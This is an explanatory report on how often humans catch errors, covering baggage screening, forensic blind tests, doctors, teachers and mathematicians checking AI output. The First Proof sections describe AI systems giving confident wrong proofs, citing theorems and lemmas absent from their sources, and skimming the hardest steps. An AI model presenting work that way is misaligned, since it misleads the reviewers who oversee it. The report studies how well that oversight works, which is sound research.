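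Most laboratory evidence suggests that the low-prevalence effect comes from a shifted threshold. When volunteers searched simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives, they missed considerably more at 2% prevalence than at 50%, mainly because they became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. Evans and colleagues also cite a laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues that found no change in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen diseased case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on the reader's threshold. The study therefore detected no loss of skill at low prevalence, but a reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted.

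A shifted threshold may not be the whole explanation. People also tend to end their search sooner when they rarely find anything, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention. In that study, 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Someone who looks briefly or thinks about something else takes in less of the image, which should reduce discrimination as well as willingness to report. Telling people to report anything doubtful can correct a strict threshold, but it can't help someone who never saw the target.

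Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, challenged the finding that people miss targets more often when they are rare. They found that people often noticed a rare target after pressing the "absent" key out of habit, and caught these mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that corrections did not remove the effect when people searched more realistic baggage images. The quick-keypress explanation also fits radiologists poorly, since they examine several images of each patient and mark the location of anything they find.

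The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, between long stretches of rare ones, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases with known answers did not catch more cancers than having two people read every mammogram.

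Rarity can also have the opposite effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rarer. When blue dots are scarce, for example, people start calling purple ones blue. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback determines which effect occurs. If it does, inspectors who never learn the right answers could become stricter as flaws become rarer, while those who do could become more lenient.

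The rarity of each type of target also seems to matter. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%. The players were amateurs, and the rarest items may have been harder to recognize for other reasons. But if professionals behave similarly, their average catch rate could be high even if they missed most examples of a rare flaw. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expects reviewers of AI output to check less and miss more as errors become rarer.

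### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have for years tested security officers during their normal work by showing them fake threats. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The officer has to flag the threat, and the machine then shows that it was fake. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, regulators in many countries require this method. It is meant both to test officers and to keep them alert by giving them something to find.

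According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has managers at each airport check the results every month, and an officer who finds less than a target percentage of the fake threats has to take remedial training. The target is secret, and GAO did not publish the scores because they were sensitive and it doubted the reliability of the data. So there is no public record of whether American screeners have become better or worse at finding the fake threats.

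Even with the scores, the TSA would struggle to answer that question. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results. Some had new X-ray machines that the software didn't work on, and others had old machines whose results staff had to upload by hand. The TSA also kept changing the test. It could replace a fake threat that nearly everyone found with a harder one, and review an image that officers often missed in case it was unrealistically difficult. Both changes make sense for training, but they push scores towards the middle, so a steady average over several years could hide a large change in officers' skill.

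A change of graders can distort the record in the same way. TSA officers also take an annual proficiency test away from the checkpoint, and the share who passed on the first attempt dipped in 2010. TSA officials told GAO that the agency had just replaced an outside contractor with its own evaluators, who scored less flexibly. The share rose by a similar amount in 2015, after the agency introduced practice runs and split the test into quarterly parts, and officials credited those changes for the improvement.

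The monthly target also counts only the fake threats an officer finds, so an officer who flagged every bag would meet it.

Fake threats can also be easier or harder to find than real ones. Some stored images show visual artifacts or impossible situations, such as an object that could not fit in the bag where it appears. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners saw artifacts in about a quarter of a representative sample of images. An officer could learn to spot these flaws and score well without getting better at recognizing bombs. Fake threats also appear far more often than real ones, so the scores come from officers who expect to find something.

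Undercover tests avoid the problem of artificial images because a person carries a real object through the checkpoint, but it can be hard to tell whether the screener, the equipment or the procedures caused a miss. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives 95% as the highest miss rate for baggage screeners. The figure comes from undercover tests that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security ran in 2015. GAO points out that these tested the equipment and the procedures as well as the officers, so the 95% is not the share of weapons that people fail to see on a screen.

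### Blind cases in forensic laboratories

Forensic examiners usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, which gives them a reason to be unusually careful. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, also runs blind tests. Its quality staff prepare evidence with a known answer, such as a fingerprint from a known person, and submit it as if it came from an ordinary investigation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the staff submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields including drugs, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts recognized only 51 of the 901 completed samples as tests.

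*Blind Testing in Firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases in which firearms examiners judged, for example, whether two bullets came from the same gun. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a real match, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons where the right answer was a definite yes or no. Their error rate on those comparisons is zero if an inconclusive answer counts as acceptable and about 40% if it counts as a failure. A published error rate therefore means little unless the testers also say how they scored these answers.

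A blind case tests the whole laboratory, and some failures have nothing to do with the examiner's judgement. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers about two and a half years of blind fingerprint cases. The examiners made no false identifications, but they did make other kinds of mistakes. When the person who left a print was in the police database, the computer search listed them as a candidate only 42% of the time, and an examiner can't identify someone who isn't on the list.

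The people who write the blind cases decide how hard they are, and a laboratory that sets its own test has an interest in a good result. Blind testing also yields little information about each person. In the mammography study, each radiologist saw only about eight hidden cases in nine months, and perhaps four of those showed cancer, so a single miss would change a radiologist's catch rate by 25 percentage points. Pooling the results of all 14 radiologists gave a usable figure, and none of them reported noticing that a case was out of place. Evans and colleagues suggested making the method a routine audit, although inventing patient records and keeping them out of the hospital's official reports had taken considerable work.

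### When to trust an expert's judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions often turn out well. They expected to disagree about how far to trust experts' intuition, but largely agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two requirements for trusting it. The work has to contain regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. An experienced nurse can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests show it, because both conditions hold. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts may have as many years of experience, but the cues are too unreliable to learn from.

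By this standard, journal reviewers are in a poor position. Flawed statistical analyses have recognizable signs, but reviewers rarely find out which flaws they missed, and few receive training. Radiologists also have regular cues, but Wolfe notes that they may never hear again about a patient whose cancer they missed. Threat image projection was partly an answer to this lack of feedback, since it gives officers immediate feedback when they find a fake threat. The bursts of frequent targets that helped volunteers find rare ones also included feedback.

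Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, where an answer comes to mind without deliberate analysis. Experts can also check work step by step, for example by recalculating a total or looking up a cited case, which requires much less feedback on past judgements. But this takes longer, and people under time pressure tend to judge work by how it looks. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is poor evidence of accuracy, because people can feel certain even in fields where nobody has learned to judge well.

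An expert who meets both conditions once may not keep meeting them. Someone who checks AI work may learn one model's typical mistakes, but the next model may make different ones. Expertise is also often limited to part of a job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Among the *BMJ* reviewers, for example, more than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomization, but reviewers were much worse at noticing errors about the context of the study. A single score for reviewing would average these two abilities, so a researcher who relied on it would not know which kinds of error reviewers were still missing.

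## How often do doctors and teachers catch AI errors?

Doctors and teachers miss many errors in AI output, much as journal reviewers missed many errors planted in manuscripts before AI. In most studies where researchers knew which outputs were wrong, professionals caught fewer than half of the errors. Results range from about 20% for inexperienced radiologists to almost 90% for senior trainees. They are hard to compare because some researchers counted the errors people fixed and others counted correct diagnoses after wrong advice.

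### Checking AI drafts

Patients can message their doctors through a hospital's website, and language models now draft some of the replies for a doctor to check and send. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area check these drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors worked through 18 simulated messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or left out something important enough to harm the patient. On average, the doctors caught about 33% of these flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

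Many of the doctors who missed an error had edited the draft, so they had presumably read it. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 35–45% of the flawed drafts were sent without any edits, or seven to nine doctors out of 20. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix each error properly, so between four and eight doctors changed each flawed draft and still left the problem in.

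After the exercise, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. On their own, these ratings would have been falsely reassuring, because most of the doctors had just sent patients wrong information.

The study is small, with 20 doctors from one hospital system and only four flawed drafts, and no real patient depended on the replies. It also doesn't report a false-alarm rate alongside the 33%. That rate would be hard to define, because doctors edit sound drafts for good reasons, such as making them friendlier. A tester would have to count only the edits that replaced correct medical information with something worse.

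Doctors seem to do better when they can compare a draft with something they already know. When they check a note of their own consultation, they remember what was said, but they may have to open a patient's record to find out that a drafted reply is wrong. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to realize that something is missing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

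The most encouraging result comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomized trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The errors occurred naturally and were not planted. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of the model's responses. The paper states that they identified most of its hallucinations, and that the model corrected itself when they asked about one. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. But the 6.5% includes only errors that the cardiologists reported, so it can't be used to work out what share of the errors they caught.

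### Wrong advice in diagnosis

Other researchers show doctors a case with a wrong AI suggestion and record whether the doctor's own answer is right. Following such suggestions too readily is called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Doctors offered sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for their reasoning, and those offered partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top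 diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

The 76.1% probably understates the harm of the flawed advice, because it averages over all six cases and the advice was sound for three of them. If the doctors did as well on those three as the other group did, they were right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The 62% therefore includes correct diagnoses by doctors who ignored the advice and so didn't catch an error. Those who read the wrong advice may well have done worse than 62%.

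The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap between the two groups could come from sound advice helping the doctors who received it, rather than wrong advice misleading the others. Every participant had taken the 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that it wasn't enough to protect them fully.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found much larger effects among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how likely an image is to show cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8%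 of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. When the suggestion was right, all three groups were correct about 80% of the time.

These figures give rough catch and false-alarm rates. Radiologists who gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the catch rate was at least 19.8% for the inexperienced group and at least 45.5% for the very experienced group. The rates could be higher, because some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating. Radiologists who gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was right must also have rejected it, so the false-alarm rate was about 20% for the inexperienced group and 18% for the very experienced group. The very experienced group therefore had a d′, a measure of how well people separate flawed from sound items, of at least 0.8. The lower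 bound for the inexperienced group is about 0, so they may have rejected wrong suggestions hardly more often than right ones.

An AI that gave the wrong rating for 30% of mammograms would be a poor product, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists go wrong when using a real product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence in general comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

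To tell whether wrong AI advice harms people's judgment or they only miss the benefit of good advice, researchers need to test the same people without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes this comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only three readers, but the wrong advice clearly made the inexperienced readers worse than they were without AI.

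A larger simulated study of 223 health professionals had similar results. They made correct decisions far more often when an AI gave them correct advice, and did worse than their baseline when its advice was wrong, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. That is a mistake if both come from the same scan, because the same shadow could mislead both the radiologist and the AI.

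This result is compatible with the others. A radiologist can be swayed by a wrong suggestion in one case and dismiss a right one in the next, and can therefore have both a low catch rate and a substantial false-alarm rate. Telling doctors to trust AI less would probably raise both rates.

### Wrong scores for teaching videos

In a study by Dong and colleagues, raters caught 44% of 26 planted errors, with a 10% false-alarm rate. They had an unusual advantage because each had already scored every video without help before rating their agreement with the AI's scores from 1 to 5. Every planted score was at least two points away from the AI's actual score, and the researchers discarded any planted error that a rater could not have verified by watching the video.

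Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off. Four points is the full length of the scale, so nearly half the time, raters missed an error that gave a very poor feature of a video the highest score or an excellent one the lowest. They also caught more of the errors that overrated a video (51%) than of those that underrated it (40%), but there were only 9 errors of the first kind and 17 of the second, so the difference could be chance.

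The 44% depends on what counts as an objection. Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the rater's agreement was 1 or 2, so a rater who chose 3 out of doubt counts as having missed it. Average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for sound scores, which suggests that many raters had doubts without rejecting the score. A randomly chosen planted error received lower agreement than a randomly chosen sound score 77% of the time, where chance is 50%, and this measure doesn't depend on the cut-off.

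The study's main weakness is its answer key. A single researcher settled the correct scores after reading both the raters' scores and the AI's commentary, so the key may lean towards the AI. The results barely changed when the researchers used the raters' average scores as the key instead, though that key may lean towards the raters, since they are the people being tested. The researchers also left out six scores that the AI itself got wrong by more than a point, so the catch rate covers only planted errors.

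### Noticing an error without correcting it

A professional can let an AI error through because they didn't notice it, or because they noticed it and didn't act. Those who didn't notice may need more knowledge or time, while those who didn't act may need to feel entitled to overrule the AI. Most studies record only the final answer, which is the same in both cases.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the failure to act. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list of which answers were right, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. For some teachers four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was too harsh. For others only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was too lenient. The researchers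 told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, and one who corrected it fully would be 0 points off.

| Given mark | Teachers told a colleague gave it | Teachers told an AI gave it |
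|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points off | 1.6 points off |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points off | 1.8 points off |

The AI label made a clear difference only when the mark was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, or 0.3 points, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and where they worked. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the difference between the labels was small and could easily be chance.

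The table also shows that teachers ended up well away from the fair mark in every condition, even though the list made it easy to calculate. For anyone relying on teachers as a check, this matters more than the label. Teachers were further off for lenient marks than for harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), an account of the study from one of the researchers' universities, says that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates regardless of the source. That is accurate, but it's easy to misread as meaning that they corrected them well.

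The study's title is slightly misleading because the error was so visible. Few teachers can have missed it for lack of knowledge, although some may not have added up the answers. Goulas and colleagues describe the effect as deference to the source of the mark, and say that it doesn't measure how well teachers would oversee AI when the right answer is unclear.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague because harshness makes an AI seem competent. They asked teachers to rate the marker's ability, and a statistical analysis attributed about 73% of the effect to these ratings. This explanation is shaky. The teachers gave the ratings after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying those marks. The paper also reports that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's in both the harsh and the lenient cases, which is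 hard to reconcile with their deferring to the AI because it seemed more able.

The experiment can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every teacher saw a wrong mark. It also had no group that marked the work without seeing a mark first, so nobody knows how close to 8 or 2 the teachers would have come by themselves.

Dong and colleagues also conclude that experts often recognize bad output without changing their ratings, but their evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Raters scored the work themselves before seeing the AI's score. They then revised their own scores in only 21% of the cases where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% of the cases where it was sound. A rater who spotted a wrong AI score had no reason to change their own, so leaving it alone was often the right response. The low revision rate also meant that planted errors did little damage, since most raters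 who failed to object to a wrong score kept their own anyway. Scoring the work first may therefore protect people from bad advice, although the study had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

Four to eight doctors edited each flawed draft of a patient message without fixing the error. They most likely hadn't seen it, since someone already rewriting a draft has little reason to leave in a wrong fact they notice.

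### Does experience protect people?

Experience protected radiologists against AI errors in all three studies that compared experience levels, but by very different amounts. The newest, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 invented breast-imaging cases, written with ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the estimates wrong. Ten trainees were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their last two years and had completed a dedicated breast-imaging rotation.

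| Study | Group | Correct without the wrong advice | Correct with the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Senior trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Brain aneurysm study | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
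| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The middle column shows how people did with correct advice in the first two studies and with no AI in the aneurysm study. The trainees' figures are for their recommendations on what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

The senior trainees lost almost nothing, while the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, lost 37 percentage points. Since the radiologists had three times the trainees' experience, a more likely explanation than trainees being better at resisting bad advice is that they had an easier task. They read written descriptions of the images, and the wrong risk estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the sound ones. A description of an obviously malignant lump plainly contradicts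 a low risk estimate next to it. The radiologists had to interpret real images, where the difference between two neighbouring ratings can be subtle.

The trainees also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Senior trainees' median rating fell from 5 for sound estimates to 1 for wrong ones, so they clearly saw the problem and acted on it. Early trainees' median fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have had some doubts but still made the wrong recommendation more than half the time. Results were worst for cancer cases, where the stakes were highest. Early trainees recommended the right next step in 92% of these cases when the estimate was sound and 48% when it was wrong.

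Practice at the exact task seems to protect people from missing AI errors, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise can be limited to part of a job. But this protection has limits. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for ultrasound specialists, describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

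Among the Greek teachers, years of experience made no significant difference. The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash Business School that the people one would expect to be the most capable users of AI were the most likely to defer to it. According to the paper, however, the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so younger and older teachers may have deferred about equally. It would be premature to pick overseers by age or comfort with computers.

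## How well do mathematicians and programmers judge AI work?

Mathematicians and programmers have an advantage over doctors who check drafted replies to patients, because a proof or program usually contains most of what a reader needs to find any mistakes. Still, experts in both fields have approved flawed AI work. It is hard to say how often, because most studies use experts to grade the AI and treat their verdicts as correct.

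### A proof that experts believed for a few days

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set the first ten problems in February. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not put the proofs online. They posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later. They did not set a grading scheme.

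OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its proofs on February 14, as the answers came out. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues thought six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. They had feedback from expert mathematicians. Other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

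By February 20, OpenAI had concluded that its proof for problem 2, which is in representation theory, was wrong. It credited the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community, but did not describe the mistake or name the person who found it. The correction took six days at most, probably because the right answer was public and many mathematicians were comparing proofs with it. Someone using AI on an unsolved problem would have neither advantage.

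Nobody can calculate the experts' catch rate from one wrong proof among six approved ones, because several of the other proofs were still under review. The errors in the proofs may also have been unusually hard to see, since OpenAI's staff chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, which would leave only mistakes they couldn't spot.

Scientific American reports that in the organisers' own tests, the AI systems produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two of the ten were right. Several outside submissions had looked credible, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the answers came out, because the answers exposed errors that reading the proofs had not.

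### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The organisers ran the second batch like a journal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to attempt a problem and check the results. A technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions.

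The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. Two or three of them refereed each solution during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026. They could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. When a referee was unsure whether an error was minor, the editors suggested asking whether a competent mathematician could fix it without the fix being checked. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or cited other work poorly.

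The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution. They rated 5 essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. If the first two grades count as a pass, 22 of the 39 solutions failed, an error prevalence of 56%. That is far higher than radiologists or baggage screeners see, so the referees had good reason to expect mistakes.

The editors' written summaries give the referees' recommendations clearly enough to compare for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 and split on 2, which is a disagreement rate of about 8%. Neither split affected whether the solution passed:

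- On one solution to problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions because of unclear wording. The other rated it essentially flawless, while noting that a passage describing the strategy was misleading or even false.
- On one solution to problem 8, the referees all saw the same large gap. The proof presented a claim as known and gave two citations, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions.

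In both cases, the referees seem to have noticed mostly the same things but set different thresholds, so the splits are weak evidence of how well they detect errors. The referees may have agreed less than it appears. They could ask each other mathematical questions, although the editors told them to make their own judgments, and on problem 8 they clearly discussed the verdict. Some splits may also be missing from the other 15 summaries. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that some solutions fell close to the passing line, so it gave the best system a score of "six or seven" out of ten.

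Graders of student proofs disagree for a different reason. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants mark the same 30 students' answers to a five-part question. Pairs of assistants agreed on 87% of the marks for correctness, but on only 70% for one of the harder parts. When they disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. These graders were students marking coursework, so their error rate is weak evidence of how often research mathematicians miss errors. But the study shows why a tester needs to know what graders disagreed about before interpreting how often they disagreed.

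The First Proof referees could also all have missed the same error, as the raters of the meiosis video did. They had two days for work that normally takes a journal half a year or more. But each problem already had a human solution, and some of the referees' comments compare the AI's ideas with the author's. A referee who knows one correct route to the answer, and whether the statement is true, has an easier job than someone refereeing a new result. Two of the rejected solutions tried to prove a false statement, which anyone who knew the answer could see at once.

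The project also has no control proofs known to be correct, so nobody knows how often its referees reject sound proofs. The organisers could have added some with little extra work, because they had a human solution to each of the ten problems and an expert had already refereed each one. Mixing these in with the anonymous proofs would have let them measure this rate, provided that the referees had not seen them before. Planting an error in a few of them would have shown how often referees catch mistakes.

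### Detail in the wrong places

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees often noticed that the AI proofs treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed over the hardest ones. One proof explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another covered easy material at length, then dealt with its most important step in one vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited well-known works unrelated to the claim.

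Some proofs filled a gap by citing a result that the source does not contain. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 3, it relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would be a form of a conjecture that was still open.

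This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. Suppose 49 of a proof's 50 steps are routine and sound, and one is hard and unjustified. A referee who checks ten steps at random has only a 20% chance of reaching the bad one, and will otherwise come away impressed by the care taken. A specialist who knows the field well enough to recognize the hard step does much better by going straight to it. Recognizing that step is probably where expertise matters most in judging AI proofs.

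ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5 contained an error that, according to the editors, a non-expert would have found hard to isolate. The problem was whether an equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT's proof that it can't used a known result as if it held at every starting point, but the result allows exceptions at a set of points to which the equilibrium assigns zero probability. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty, and ChatGPT had described this step as the key point of the proof. All three referees recommended rejection.

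Correct proofs could be hard to judge too. A correct solution to problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees guessed that it meant a condition from the problem statement and judged the proof correct on that reading, but a referee who guessed differently might have rejected it. Another correct proof was so tangled that a referee struggled to check it line by line. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct proofs took mathematicians hours to decipher. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

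### The third batch

The third batch tested newer models on ten new problems in early October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade solutions from five systems. This time, they scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong solution could receive a negative correctness score, while a blank or an admitted partial result received zero. A solution counted as correct if the reviewers' average score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

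| System | Main AI model | Problems correct (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The new scoring changed which proofs the referees saw. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing for five problems, so it was right on three of the five it attempted. Withholding proofs that a system can tell are wrong helps users, but it could make the referees' job harder, because the flawed proofs that remain contain mistakes the system's own checks missed. Nobody has measured whether referees also miss those mistakes more often.

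First Proof states that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. The June baseline is also open to argument, because a gain of two to reach nine implies that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June, when the editors passed only six of its solutions. The seventh is presumably the problem it left unanswered because of a technical fault, which the editors thought it would probably have solved.

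First Proof's scores can't show whether its referees have become more or less accurate. Each batch used new problems, and nobody has reported giving the same proof to referees in two batches, so a rise in pass rates could come from better AI, easier problems or more lenient referees. Other evidence of AI progress in mathematics is overwhelming, so the rise in capability is real, but the referees' accuracy may have changed too. The organisers plan a fourth batch for the first half of January 2027.

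### Mistakes found after release

Errors found after publication make review look less reliable than the referees' agreement does. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes using OSVerify, an AI system that checks proofs, on eleven papers by OpenAI about central problems in mathematics. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every paper. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after the papers were revised.

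The internal review missed at least one mistake in each of the eleven papers. Its catch rate can't be calculated from this, because it may have caught many other mistakes before release, and nobody outside OpenAI can count those. Still, a mathematician who relied on the review would have been right about the main conclusions but wrong to think that the papers had no significant mistakes.

OpenAI also released a much larger set of results on October 6, 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results in *On mass-produced math*, 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, together nearly 5% of the total. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

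The 5% is a minimum because it covers only mistakes that someone found in four days. Readers who looked harder would presumably have found more, as OSVerify's eleven out of eleven suggests, though papers on the most ambitious problems may contain more mistakes than most.

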